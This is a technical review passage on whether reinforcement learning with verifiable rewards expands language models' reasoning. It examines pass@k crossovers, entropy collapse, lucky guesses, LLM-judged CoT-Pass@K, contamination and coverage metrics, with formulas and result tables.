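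Yang concludes that a 2–3% minority of problems causes the whole loss at large k, since the base model no longer overtakes the trained model once these "locked" problems are removed. At k = 128 this result is guaranteed, because the locked problems are exactly the ones that only the base model solved. A better test replaces each problem's success rate after training with the average for problems that were equally difficult before training. In Yang's fitted model, this eliminates ProRL's crossover and moves DeepScaleR's from 23 attempts to 51. Training's unequal effects on equally difficult problems therefore explain much of the loss, at least in these two models.

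In the same analysis, Yang found that RLVR made most hard problems easier and a few practically unsolvable, contrary to a common description of its effect. With a single response curve, Yang estimated β at 1.24 for DeepScaleR and 1.81 for ProRL, which would mean that training makes the hardest problems harder. The estimates fell to 0.96 and 0.84 when equally hard problems were allowed to respond differently.

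Yang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO in four ways and tested each version on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at between 178 and 234 attempts per problem, and at 4,096 attempts they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems. The crossover was statistically reliable only for the version trained with groups of eight. Training reduced the number of different answers per problem from 18.2 to between 4.0 and 4.4.

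These runs partly test Zhou's account. A problem with a 1% success rate yields at least one correct attempt in 4% of groups of four but in 15% of groups of sixteen, so larger groups should preserve more of the rare solutions. Yet the version trained with groups of sixteen was 16 problems behind at 4,096 attempts, while the version trained with groups of four was 10 behind. The differences are small enough to be noise, and training lasted only 100 updates. Still, the runs provide no evidence that sampling rare successes more often prevents the loss.

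Crossovers don't always occur, either. In the same test on 1,060 problems, Yang found no statistically supported loss for two RL-trained models with seven billion parameters each. This result is compatible with Liu's theorem, which implies a crossover only under fine coverage, but it doesn't fit the claim that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss at large k.

### Entropy collapse

Researchers often describe the narrowing of a model's responses in terms of entropy. At each step, the entropy of the next-token distribution is

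H = −Σ π(token) × log π(token)

where π is the probability that the model gives each token. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that average entropy dropped sharply early in training unless the developers intervened, and that accuracy levelled off as entropy ran out. According to Leon Ericsson's blog summary of the paper (2025), they studied eleven models from four families. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains.

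Cui and colleagues fitted the relationship between accuracy R and entropy H with

R = −a × e^H + b

where a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. As H approaches 0, e^H approaches 1 and R approaches b − a. The formula therefore predicts a ceiling on accuracy, which the model reaches when it has no entropy left to lose.

The decline has a simple cause. If a model gives one token a probability of 90% and the only alternative 10%, reinforcing the likely token until it reaches 95% lowers the entropy from 0.33 to 0.20. Reinforcing the unlikely one until it reaches 20% raises the entropy to 0.50. *CE-GPPO* (2025) contains a derivation of the general rule, in which the change in entropy is approximately

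ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(log π, π × A)

Here η is the step size, A is a token's advantage, and Cov is the covariance over possible tokens. Entropy falls when the tokens a model already prefers tend to have higher advantages. As *ENVS* (2026) reports, Cui and colleagues found a positive covariance throughout training with PPO, GRPO, RLOO and Reinforce++. On-policy training makes this likely because a fairly good model usually succeeds by choosing the tokens it prefers.

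The formula does not predict pass@k. A model with a success rate near 1 on every problem could have very low entropy and perfect coverage. Another model could have high entropy and solve nothing if it chose randomly among many wordings of one failed approach.

Liu derives a similar formula from the exponential tilt, but for the entropy of the choice among strategies. In the two-strategy example, that entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.06 as A's probability rises from 0.70 to 0.99. But Cui and colleagues measured token entropy, which rose by 0.42 in one of Liu's simulations while strategy entropy fell by 0.63. The derivation therefore shows that the tilt can produce a law of the same form, but it doesn't explain the law Cui and colleagues observed.

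Later experiments suggest that the trade-off between entropy and accuracy is not fixed. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) adjusted training to keep a model's entropy around its original level. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving and passed that of a model trained without the adjustment. If accuracy could improve only as entropy fell, the model with stable entropy should have made no lasting progress.

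High entropy does not guarantee progress, though. A practitioners' report, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes one group of runs in which entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated, and others in which low entropy accompanied useful sharpening. The effect of entropy may also change during training. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) links early gains to falling entropy in incorrect attempts, and later gains to reinforcing tokens that still have high entropy.

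The most direct evidence on coverage is still Yue and colleagues' temperature test, in which restoring the trained model's entropy recovered only a little of its lost pass@k. Extra randomness does not specifically bring back the approach that would have solved a lost problem. On Yang's locked problems, even giving the model thousands of tokens of a correct solution usually failed to bring that approach back.

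## Does one correct answer in hundreds of attempts show that a model can reason?

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts ends in the right answer, regardless of how the model reached it. At k = 1,024, a base model can get credit for a problem it failed 1,023 times. Critics of Yue and colleagues' conclusion argue that many of these rare successes are lucky guesses. If so, a base model's lead at large k is poor evidence that it can solve more problems by reasoning.

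### How far guessing can go

Since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a program that picked one at random would be right with probability 0.001. Its score with 1,024 attempts would be

pass@1,024 = 1 − 0.999^1,024 ≈ 64%

Random guessing would solve about 19 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 with 1,024 attempts at each. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, the trained model solved 19 problems with that many attempts and the base model solved 23. Guessing would solve only 6% of the problems with 64 attempts and 0.1% with one, so the objection that correct answers could be lucky guesses matters mainly at large k.

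A language model that can't solve a problem usually still writes a derivation, and its mistakes lead to some numbers much more often than others. If g is the probability that an attempt reaches the right answer through unsound reasoning, the chance of at least one such success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − g)^k. The value of g can be far above or below 0.001, the chance of guessing correctly if all 1,000 possible answers were equally likely.

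One AIME 2024 problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items, the rarest of which has 195 owners. The answer therefore has to be a whole number from 0 to 195, and 1,024 random guesses in that range would include the right one 99.5% of the time. On another problem, a model might make the same mistake and reach the same wrong number almost every time, so extra attempts would hardly help.

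Two mistakes can also combine to give the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a response by Qwen2.5-32B to a problem about rhombuses drawn on a hyperbola. The model wrongly assumed that the rhombus had to be a square. A correct calculation for a square gives 960, but the model also used the wrong coordinates for a corner, which halved the result to the right answer, 480.

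Guessing helps both models, so it can produce a crossover only if it helps the base model more. It plausibly does, because reinforcement learning can make a model's answers less varied, and a model that tries fewer different answers has fewer chances to be right by luck. For example, on the few problems that the RL-trained models in Yang's tests stopped solving, the attempts tended to converge on one wrong answer.

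Guessing is usually much harder in programming, because one program has to give the right output on every unit test. Many tests require specific numbers or text, and passing several of those by luck is practically impossible. Yes-or-no tests are easier to guess. Random outputs would pass ten independent ones about once in 1,024 tries, which is about as often as a random guess would match an AIME answer. A flawed program can also pass if the tests miss its flaw, but it must still handle the tested cases correctly. Yue and colleagues treat pass@k as reliable for code because guessing is so unlikely to work. They found crossovers in code too, so guessing can't fully explain them.

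### Reading the successful attempts

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues took the problems that a model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of its attempts. They read the chains of thought that led to the right answer, looking for at least one that was sound.

On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that seemed easy to guess. They told Qwen2.5-7B to answer each problem without reasoning, sampled its answers many times, and removed the problems it got right occasionally but in fewer than about 5% of attempts. They kept problems it often answered correctly, since these were probably easy enough to solve properly. The filter removed 12 of the 30 problems, and the pass@k curves on the other 18 followed much the same pattern as before.

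| Rarely solved problems | Base model, with a sound chain | Trained model, with a sound chain |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after filtering | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Visual mathematics | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The base model solved a seventh problem in the AIME group, but Yue and colleagues left it out because the response skipped steps and they could not tell whether the reasoning was sound.

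The GSM8K result is fairly strong evidence that the base model's rare successes on easy problems include real solutions. A standard 95% confidence interval for 24 out of 25 is 80% to nearly 100%. But GSM8K consists of grade-school problems, and the argument about guessing is mostly about the AIME. For the AIME results, the interval is 36% to nearly 100% for 5 out of 6, and 22% to 96% for 4 out of 6. These intervals are too wide to tell whether there was almost no guessing or a great deal of it, or which model guesses more. The base model led by only four problems on the full AIME, so a few lucky answers could account for its lead.

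*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports that, in a manual check of randomly chosen outputs, most correct answers had valid reasoning behind them, particularly at larger k. The paper gives no counts, so it adds only a little to Yue and colleagues' evidence.

Readers also have to decide what counts as sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues present one of the base model's responses to the problem about the town as an example of correct reasoning. The model twice reaches an impossible result, notices the error and starts again. On the third try it uses the right formula but gets two sums wrong, writing 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the model still gets the right answer, 73. This response would satisfy a reader who wants to know whether the model found the method, but not a strict examiner.

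### CoT-Pass@K

Reading thousands of chains by hand would take too long, so Wen and colleagues used a language model as the judge. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if the final answer is right and the judge finds no serious error in the chain of thought. If d of n attempts meet both conditions, the estimate for a problem is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n − d, K) / C(n, K)

This is the usual pass@k estimator with d in place of the number of correct answers, so it can never exceed pass@k.

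Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, one of the pairs for which Yue and colleagues had found a crossover on AIME 2024. They used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with eight billion parameters, to judge each chain three times. They instructed it to look for missing steps and errors in calculation, logic and concepts, even if the final answer was correct. They then calculated the score under three rules, which accepted a chain if any, most or all of its verdicts were favourable. They also read some of the chains, concentrating on problems that the base model sometimes answered correctly but for which the judge rejected every chain.

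The base model again caught up with the trained model as K grew when only final answers were scored. Under CoT-Pass@K, however, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to K = 1,024. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could produce sound solutions given enough attempts. The trained model had no advantage on Minerva.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) claimed in an earlier version of the paper that reinforcement learning improves CoT-Pass@K "for all values of K". The 2026 version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, claims only that reinforcement learning can extend the reasoning boundary if the training is good and the benchmark suitable. It attributes the result on Minerva to a mismatch between training and testing, since Minerva has many physics questions and free-form answers, while DAPO's training problems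 were all mathematics with whole-number answers. This explanation is plausible, but the positive result comes from one pair of models and 60 AIME problems.

A second pair of models did not show the effect. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B is an RL-trained version of the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On both AIME exams, the two models scored about the same at large K, even on CoT-Pass@K. Wen and colleagues suspect that distillation had already taught the distilled model most of what reinforcement learning could add in mathematics.

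They considered ordinary pass@k reliable for programming, and there they found gains in models trained from the same base model. Nvidia's AceReason-Nemotron-7B outscored the base model at up to 1,024 attempts on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench. Skywork-OR1-7B also stayed ahead on the newest version, and at large K its entire lead came from medium and hard problems. These results conflict with the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found for CodeR1-Zero and DeepCoder-14B. Since guessing has little effect on code, the conflict must have another cause, such as differences in the models, their training or the problems.

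### Why rewarding answers can favour sound reasoning

RLVR rewards only the final answer, so it is not obvious why it would improve the reasoning that leads there. Wen and colleagues offer a theorem. For a given problem, let p_c be the probability that the model writes a sound chain. Let α be the probability of a right answer after a sound chain, and β the probability after an unsound one. The average reward is then

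μ = p_c × α + (1 − p_c) × β

If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected GRPO advantages in a large group are

- for sound chains, (α − μ)/σ = (1 − p_c)(α − β)/σ
- for unsound chains, (β − μ)/σ = −p_c(α − β)/σ

If sound chains reach the right answer more often than unsound ones (α > β), the expected advantage is positive for sound chains and negative for unsound ones, so on average training makes sound chains more likely. Suppose 20% of a model's chains are sound, and that sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26 and its standard deviation σ is about 0.44, so the expected advantage is about +1.46 for a sound chain and −0.36 for an unsound one.

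An unsound chain that reaches the right answer gets the same advantage as a sound one. Training favours sound chains only because they reach the right answer more often. If some shortcut were more reliable than the model's careful reasoning, α would be smaller than β and training would favour the shortcut. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suspect that it explains why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and mixed languages.

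The theorem also requires p_c to be above zero, because GRPO cannot reinforce sound chains if the model never writes any for a problem. The theorem therefore describes how existing sound chains become more common, which is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view that training makes better use of what the base model can already do. It treats each problem separately, although updates on other problems can lower p_c. Wen and colleagues note that it does not guarantee improvement on new problems.

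The researchers repeated DAPO's training, judging the chains of thought along the way. The share of correct answers with a sound chain rose from the first steps, and CoT-Pass@K on the AIME also rose. After 400 steps, of the training problems the model had fully learned, it answered most correctly almost every time, but on the median problem the judge still found flawed reasoning in about 30% of the correct responses. Further training can do little to fix these flaws, because GRPO gets no signal from a group of responses whose answers are all correct.

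They also tested the chains without relying on the judge, by fine-tuning copies of Qwen2.5-32B on chains from different stages of training and testing each copy on the AIME. Copies trained on later chains scored higher, even when the judge had marked those chains as wrong, and the copy trained on the finished model's chains nearly matched that model's pass@1. This is good evidence that the typical chain improved. Wen and colleagues go further and write that such chains can't be sampled directly from base models. The experiment doesn't show this, because a few equally good chains among the base model's responses would have made little difference to a copy trained on all of them.

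Other experiments suggest that the theorem's assumption often fails outside competition mathematics. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model, on 40 kinds of automatically generated puzzles and exercises. They measured two properties of its chains:

- Causal importance is how much the answer depends on the chain. They cut the chain off at each token in turn, forced the model to answer, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full chain.
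- Sufficiency is whether the chain contains enough information to determine the answer. They deleted the answer from the chain and checked whether another model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the same answer with and without seeing the question.

During training, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17, even though accuracy generally rose. On 18 tasks, causal importance was close to zero at the end, so the model's answer was practically fixed before it wrote the chain. In that case, a sound chain is hardly more likely than an unsound one to precede the right answer, so α and β are nearly equal and training barely tends to favour sound reasoning.

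Both properties reliably improved on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. A small amount of training on good example chains beforehand also helped, as did an extra reward for the two properties. The results show that better answers don't guarantee better reasoning, though they come mainly from a small model, and neither property is the same as correctness.

### How reliable is the judge?

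A judge's occasional mistakes can raise CoT-Pass@K substantially when K is large, because one approved chain is enough to count a problem as solved. Suppose that 20 of 1,024 attempts reach the right answer, all through unsound chains, and that the judge wrongly approves 10% of such chains. The chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

Requiring three favourable verdicts reduces this to 2% if the judge's errors are independent, as Wen and colleagues assume. But a judge that misses an error because the mathematics is too hard for it will probably miss it again.

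A judge can also make the opposite error and reject sound chains of reasoning, which affects the base model more. Suppose the base model produces two sound chains in 1,024 attempts and the trained model produces 100. If each verdict on a sound chain has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, and all three verdicts must be favourable, a sound chain is accepted only 34% of the time. The judge would then reject both of the base model's sound chains 43% of the time, but would almost never reject all 100 of the trained model's. A strict judge can therefore make it appear that only the trained model can solve a problem that both can solve.

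The judge is itself a reasoning model, so it may also score the long, explicit chains that reinforcement learning tends to produce higher than a base model's terse ones because of their style. The instruction to look for missing steps could add to this bias. Wen and colleagues' manual checks offer some protection, since they agreed with the judge in the rejections the paper describes, but they covered only a selection of cases.

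Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the judge directly. They took 720 correct solutions by newer Qwen models to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and used a program to introduce errors. The program changed a single number in the middle of the chain in one version and deleted the last quarter of the chain in another, keeping the final answer each time. They then ran Wen and colleagues' procedure, with nearly the same instructions and three verdicts per solution.

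The original judge accepted 90% of the unedited solutions and 92% of those with a changed number. Two larger judges accepted 93% and 98% of solutions, whether or not a number had been changed. Deleting a quarter of the chain also made little difference. The larger judges' rejection rates rose sharply only when the final answer was wrong, and rose less if the chain had been altered to agree with the wrong answer. The original judge accepted most solutions even when the final answer was wrong.

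This is strong evidence that the judges don't check a chain line by line, but weaker evidence that they would miss a serious misconception, such as treating every rhombus as a square. One altered number in a long solution can look like a typo if the following steps still use the right value.

The audit also doesn't explain the gap on the AIME. If the judge had accepted almost everything, CoT-Pass@K would have been nearly equal to pass@k, and the base model would have caught up on both. Wen and colleagues' judge rejected many of the base model's chains, so it was responding to something in them, which could have been unsound reasoning, poor presentation or an answer that didn't follow from the text. Taşaltı and colleagues did not test DAPO-Qwen-32B, so their study does not replicate the comparison itself.

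They did find that the choice of measure makes less difference for newer models. With 64 attempts per problem, pass@k exceeded CoT-Pass@K by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models, but by only 4.1 points for models released in 2026. They attribute the smaller gap to judges that mostly follow the final answer. Newer models may also guess less, and the gap alone can't show which explanation is correct.

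### Answers the model has seen before

A base model might also succeed because its pretraining data included the problem, which researchers call contamination. A model that was trained on the answer might recall it in a few attempts out of a thousand. A judge could catch this if the model recalls only the number, since the chain of thought may then be nonsense. But if the model recalls the published solution, the chain will look sound to both a judge and a human reader.

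Wen and colleagues found a larger gap on AIME 2025, which took place after Qwen2.5-32B's training data ended, than on AIME 2024, and they suggest contamination as one reason. They say the base model's success on MATH-500 and AMC23 may also be due to contamination, or those problems may be easy enough for it to solve unaided, and it is hard to tell which without knowing the training data. The difference between two 30-problem exams is also weak evidence of contamination, since one exam may suit a model better.

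Yang's set of 1,060 competition problems contains none from DeepScaleR's reinforcement-learning data. Two small RL-trained models still fell behind their base model on these problems, starting somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts. Overlap with that training data therefore can't be the cause, but the base model could have seen some of the problems in pretraining.

Problems generated by a program from templates avoid most of the risk of contamination, because the exact questions are unlikely to be online. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) used such problems for this reason and still found a crossover. On one set of probability problems that differed from the training problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did much better than its RL-trained versions at large k. Guessing, rather than contamination, is a likely explanation for that result, because the test problems in that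 set had only 30 different answers among them, and in a version closer to the training problems, the base model solved every problem within 8,192 attempts.

### Requiring more than one success

Dragoi and colleagues propose to deal with lucky answers by requiring a minimum success rate. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which a model's success rate p is at least τ, and it requires no judge. In the invented benchmark from the first section, the base model has p = 0.1 on all ten problems, and the trained model has p = 0.9 on seven and p = 0 on three. At τ = 0.05, the base model covers 100% of the problems and the trained model 70%. At τ = 0.2, the base model covers none and the trained model still 70%.

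Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) × Cover@τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

The weight has the same formula as the marginal value of p in the previous section. When k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. At k = 1,024, 99% of the weight lies on thresholds below 0.45%, so the score depends almost entirely on whether a model solves problems at least once in a few hundred attempts. If one model has the higher Cover@τ at every threshold, it also has the higher pass@k at every k, so two pass@k curves can cross only if the Cover@τ curves cross.

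On the probability problems, the base model led only at very low thresholds. It did well at thresholds below τ = 0.01, but its coverage had dropped sharply by τ = 0.025. Random guessing among 30 answers would succeed 3.3% of the time, so guessing could account for successes at these rates.

Dragoi and colleagues also averaged the results over five kinds of generated mathematics problem, again using test problems that differed from the training problems. KL-Cov is a variant of the training that limits the loss of entropy.

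| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (base) | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| PPO | 18.4% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

Every trained model reached a success rate of at least 20% on more problems than the base model did. Training therefore raised the success rate on some problems from below 20% to at least 20%, rather than only making the model more consistent on problems it could already solve that often. On a separate set of integration problems, most trained models also did better than the base model, but one rewarded for unlikely solutions did worse on all three measures.

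These results don't refute Yue and colleagues, who asked which problems a model can solve at all. A threshold of 20% excludes lucky guesses, but it also excludes a hard problem that the model solves by sound reasoning once in a hundred attempts. A lower threshold would keep more of those problems, and could still exclude lucky guesses if it stayed above the rate at which guessing succeeds. Guessing uniformly among the AIME's 1,000 possible answers gives a 64% chance of at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts, but only a 0.4% chance of five or more. Requiring five correct answers would still not exclude memorised answers or a wrong method that often gives the right number.

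## Can reinforcement learning make a model solve problems its base model could not?

A report that a trained model solves problems its base model "could not" can mean three things. The base model may have had no chance of writing a correct response. It may have failed in all k attempts an evaluator gave it. Or its chance may have been too small for a success to show up in any practical number of attempts. RLVR can produce new successes in one of these senses but not in another.

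### What counts as new

A base model almost never has zero chance. The function that turns the network's raw token scores z into probabilities is called softmax:

P(token i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. An exponential is never zero, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. If any correct response fits within the length limit, the success rate p is above zero. Nucleus sampling is an exception, and a computer can round a tiny probability down to zero, but neither says much about what the model has learned.

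This sense of "new" is too strict to be useful, because by this standard even pretraining teaches a model nothing new. An untrained network that gave equal probability to each of 150,000 tokens would still write a particular 100-token solution about once in 10^518 attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the same point about softmax in *The Invisible Leash?* and instead count the problems a model solves within a stated number of attempts.

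Nearly all experiments count a problem as unsolved if the model fails all n attempts, but those failures only put an upper limit on p, the model's chance of solving the problem in a single attempt. With 95% confidence, p is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. That limit is 2.3% after 128 failures, 0.3% after 1,024 and 0.04% after 8,192. A problem that counts as unsolved in one study could therefore count as solved in another that gave the same model more attempts.

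Problems can also enter or leave the solved set by chance. An evaluator who tested one unchanged model twice would see it solve some problems only the first time and others only the second. On average the two numbers would be equal, so a difference between them is better evidence of a real change than either number alone.

Problems that a model solves too rarely for sampling to be practical are harder to study. If the success rate p is one in a billion, an evaluator would need about 700 million attempts for an even chance of one success. During training, GRPO with groups of eight would need an average of 125 million groups to produce one correct attempt. Researchers can't measure such a low success rate directly, so they have to infer it from how well the model handles the parts of the problem.

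### Problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues compared several RL-trained models with their base models problem by problem. Their July 2025 paper was subtitled "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin", which they later changed to "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin".

Most models made 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem. They made between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, and 1,024 or 2,048 on other tasks, which included programming, science and factual questions. OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, was tested only on mathematics, with just 256 attempts per problem.

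| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

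Every model lost more problems than it gained. Under the sign test, chance is unlikely to explain the imbalance for the first five models, but it could easily explain it for Phi-4-reasoning-plus and OLMo-2-1B. OLMo probably has many gains and losses partly because of the small number of attempts, which leaves more problems near the threshold of being solved once.

The raw counts understate how often models learned to solve new problems, because the base models had already solved far more problems than they had failed. ProRL's base model solved 2,563 problems and failed 841. ProRL version 2 lost 6.8% of the solved problems and gained 5.7% of the unsolved ones. In mathematics alone, it lost 62 of 1,411 (4.4%) and gained 9 of 136 (6.6%), so an unsolved problem was slightly more likely to become solved than a solved one was to be lost. Coverage in mathematics still fell by 53 problems.

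ProRL's gains were mostly in solving problems with fewer attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, it solved 96% of problems with one attempt, against 12% for the base model, but both solved all of them with 2,048. On three other Reasoning Gym tasks, version 1 of ProRL was still ahead of the base model at the largest number of attempts. On an animal leg-counting task, it solved 28% with one attempt, against 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the base model solved 40%.

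Some of the gains seem to be real changes in how the model reasons. Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, under ProRL and its base model. On the olympiad problems that ProRL had gained, the perplexity of Sonnet's solutions was 1.38 under ProRL and 1.65 under the base model. On problems that ProRL had lost, the solutions had a higher perplexity under ProRL than under the base model. If the gains had all been luck, we would not expect this difference between the two groups. But the evidence on gained problems comes from only a handful of problems in one benchmark.

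The answer can depend heavily on the benchmark. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the 7B version of AceReason-Nemotron stayed ahead of its base model on most versions of LiveCodeBench. But across all the non-mathematical tasks that Wu and colleagues tested, including LiveCodeBench, the same model solved 23 problems that its base model did not and failed to solve 47 that its base model did.

The total number of problems solved can also stay the same even when the set of solved problems changes. On one part of the LiveBench benchmark, AceReason-Nemotron-7B and its base model each solved 12 problems, but only 10 were the same.

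The losses grew with training. Wu and colleagues compared checkpoints from one run with its starting model, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, at 256 attempts per problem. On OlympiadBench, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 after 30 steps. After 300 steps, it had gained only 5 and lost 61. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, some middle checkpoints solved more problems than the starting model, but the final one solved fewer.

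### Gains that later training undoes

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that reinforcement learning extends the range of problems a model can solve, but that training on problems it already solves hides this gain. They call updates on problems with at least one correct attempt in eight "overtraining", because these updates barely improve pass@k at large k and still make the model's responses less varied.

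Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 epochs, or passes through the roughly 7,500 MATH training problems, with a group of eight attempts per problem. The share of groups with at least seven correct attempts rose from 16% at the start to 64% by the end. The success rate on training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@1 on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%.

| Average of Minerva and OlympiadBench | Base model | Epoch 5 | Epoch 20 |
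|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 26.5% | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Pass@256 | 79.7% | 75.2% | 70.6% |

Stopping at epoch 5 would have avoided only about half of the loss in pass@256. The last 15 epochs raised pass@1 by 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.6, which is a strong argument for stopping early. But the first five epochs had already lowered pass@256 by almost as much, compared with the base model's scores, averaged here from the paper's main results.

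Chen and colleagues tracked 265 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two epochs of training, the model solved 70 of them at least once. By epoch 20 that number had dropped to 38, and the model no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

Many of the 70 could be luck, as the paper's appendix acknowledges. Suppose that a model has not changed, and that it succeeds c times on a problem in two runs of 256 attempts. The probability that all the successes fall in the second run is

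C(256, c) / C(512, c)

which is 50% for one success, 25% for two and 3% for five. Of the 70 problems, 43 had exactly one success and only 3 had five or more. At epoch 20, 3 of the 38 gained problems had at least five successes after training, whereas 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five before it. Some gains are probably real, but on this stricter count the losses outnumber them by about ten to one.

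The scoring may also matter. The tracked set includes 193 unsolved OlympiadBench problems, but only about 145 are unsolved in the main results, based on the base model's pass@256. In the main results, a response counts as correct if any of its boxed expressions matches the answer. If the tracking used a stricter rule, the base model had solved some of the "unsolved" problems but presented its answers badly.

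### Training only on failures

Chen and colleagues also tested this more directly by training separate models, each using only groups with zero, one, four or eight correct attempts out of eight. The model trained only on groups with no correct attempts had a higher pass@256 than the base model on both of the harder benchmarks. Training on groups with more correct attempts tended to lower pass@256.

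GRPO cannot learn from a group of attempts that are all wrong, so Chen and colleagues used a method that gives each wrong attempt a reward of −1 without comparing it with the others in its group. The model therefore learned only what not to write, without hints, worked solutions or easier versions of the problems.

Making a wrong answer less likely can help because it can make the right answer more likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 0.2% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 60%. If training halves the share of that wrong answer, and the other answers grow in proportion, the right answer rises to 0.35%. Pass@1 barely changes, but pass@256 on the problem rises from 40% to 59%.

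The experiment does not show that the model learned from problems it could never solve, because eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a problem is beyond the model. A problem with a pass@256 of 99% still produces an all-wrong group of eight 87% of the time. Many of the all-wrong groups must therefore have come from problems that the base model could already solve occasionally.

Chen and colleagues turned the result into a training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which gives each problem a weight according to how much it could still add to pass@k. The training program does not know p, only that m of n attempts were correct. BBG starts by treating all values of p as equally likely, updates this distribution on the m successes, and averages the marginal value of p over the result:

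u(m; n, k) = E[k(1 − p)^(k − 1)] = k × Π_j (n − m + j) / (n + 1 + j), for j from 1 to k − 1

For eight attempts and k = 256, the weight is 8.73 after no successes, 0.27 after one and below 0.01 after two or more. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues set k to 16, so the weights fall more gradually, from 6.00 after no successes to 2.09, 0.66 and 0.19 after one, two and three, and the method excludes problems with four or more successes. They combined it with an existing technique that reduces the weight of the reward for correct attempts to 0.3 of its normal value.

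| Benchmark | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, BBG | Pass@256, base | Pass@256, ordinary training | Pass@256, BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

BBG kept most of the usual gain in pass@1 and avoided the loss in coverage. GRPO did slightly better on the first attempt, with 39.6% on OlympiadBench and 77.5% on MATH-500. The evidence that BBG extends coverage beyond the base model is weak, because its lead at k = 256 amounts to two problems on MATH-500, three on AIME 2025 and less than one on Minerva, and each method had only one training run.

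### A benchmark of problems that small models fail

A base model given a thousand attempts leaves few problems unsolved on an ordinary benchmark, so there is little room to show that training helped. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark made up entirely of problems that base models failed to solve.

They began with 53,682 problems from two reinforcement learning datasets, DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR. They kept only problems with whole-number answers and removed multiple-choice questions, because checking programs often misread other formats and mark correct answers wrong. They then removed every problem that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved within 16 attempts and took a random sample of the rest. To exclude problems with errors in the answer key, they required that o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini reach the listed answer within two attempts.

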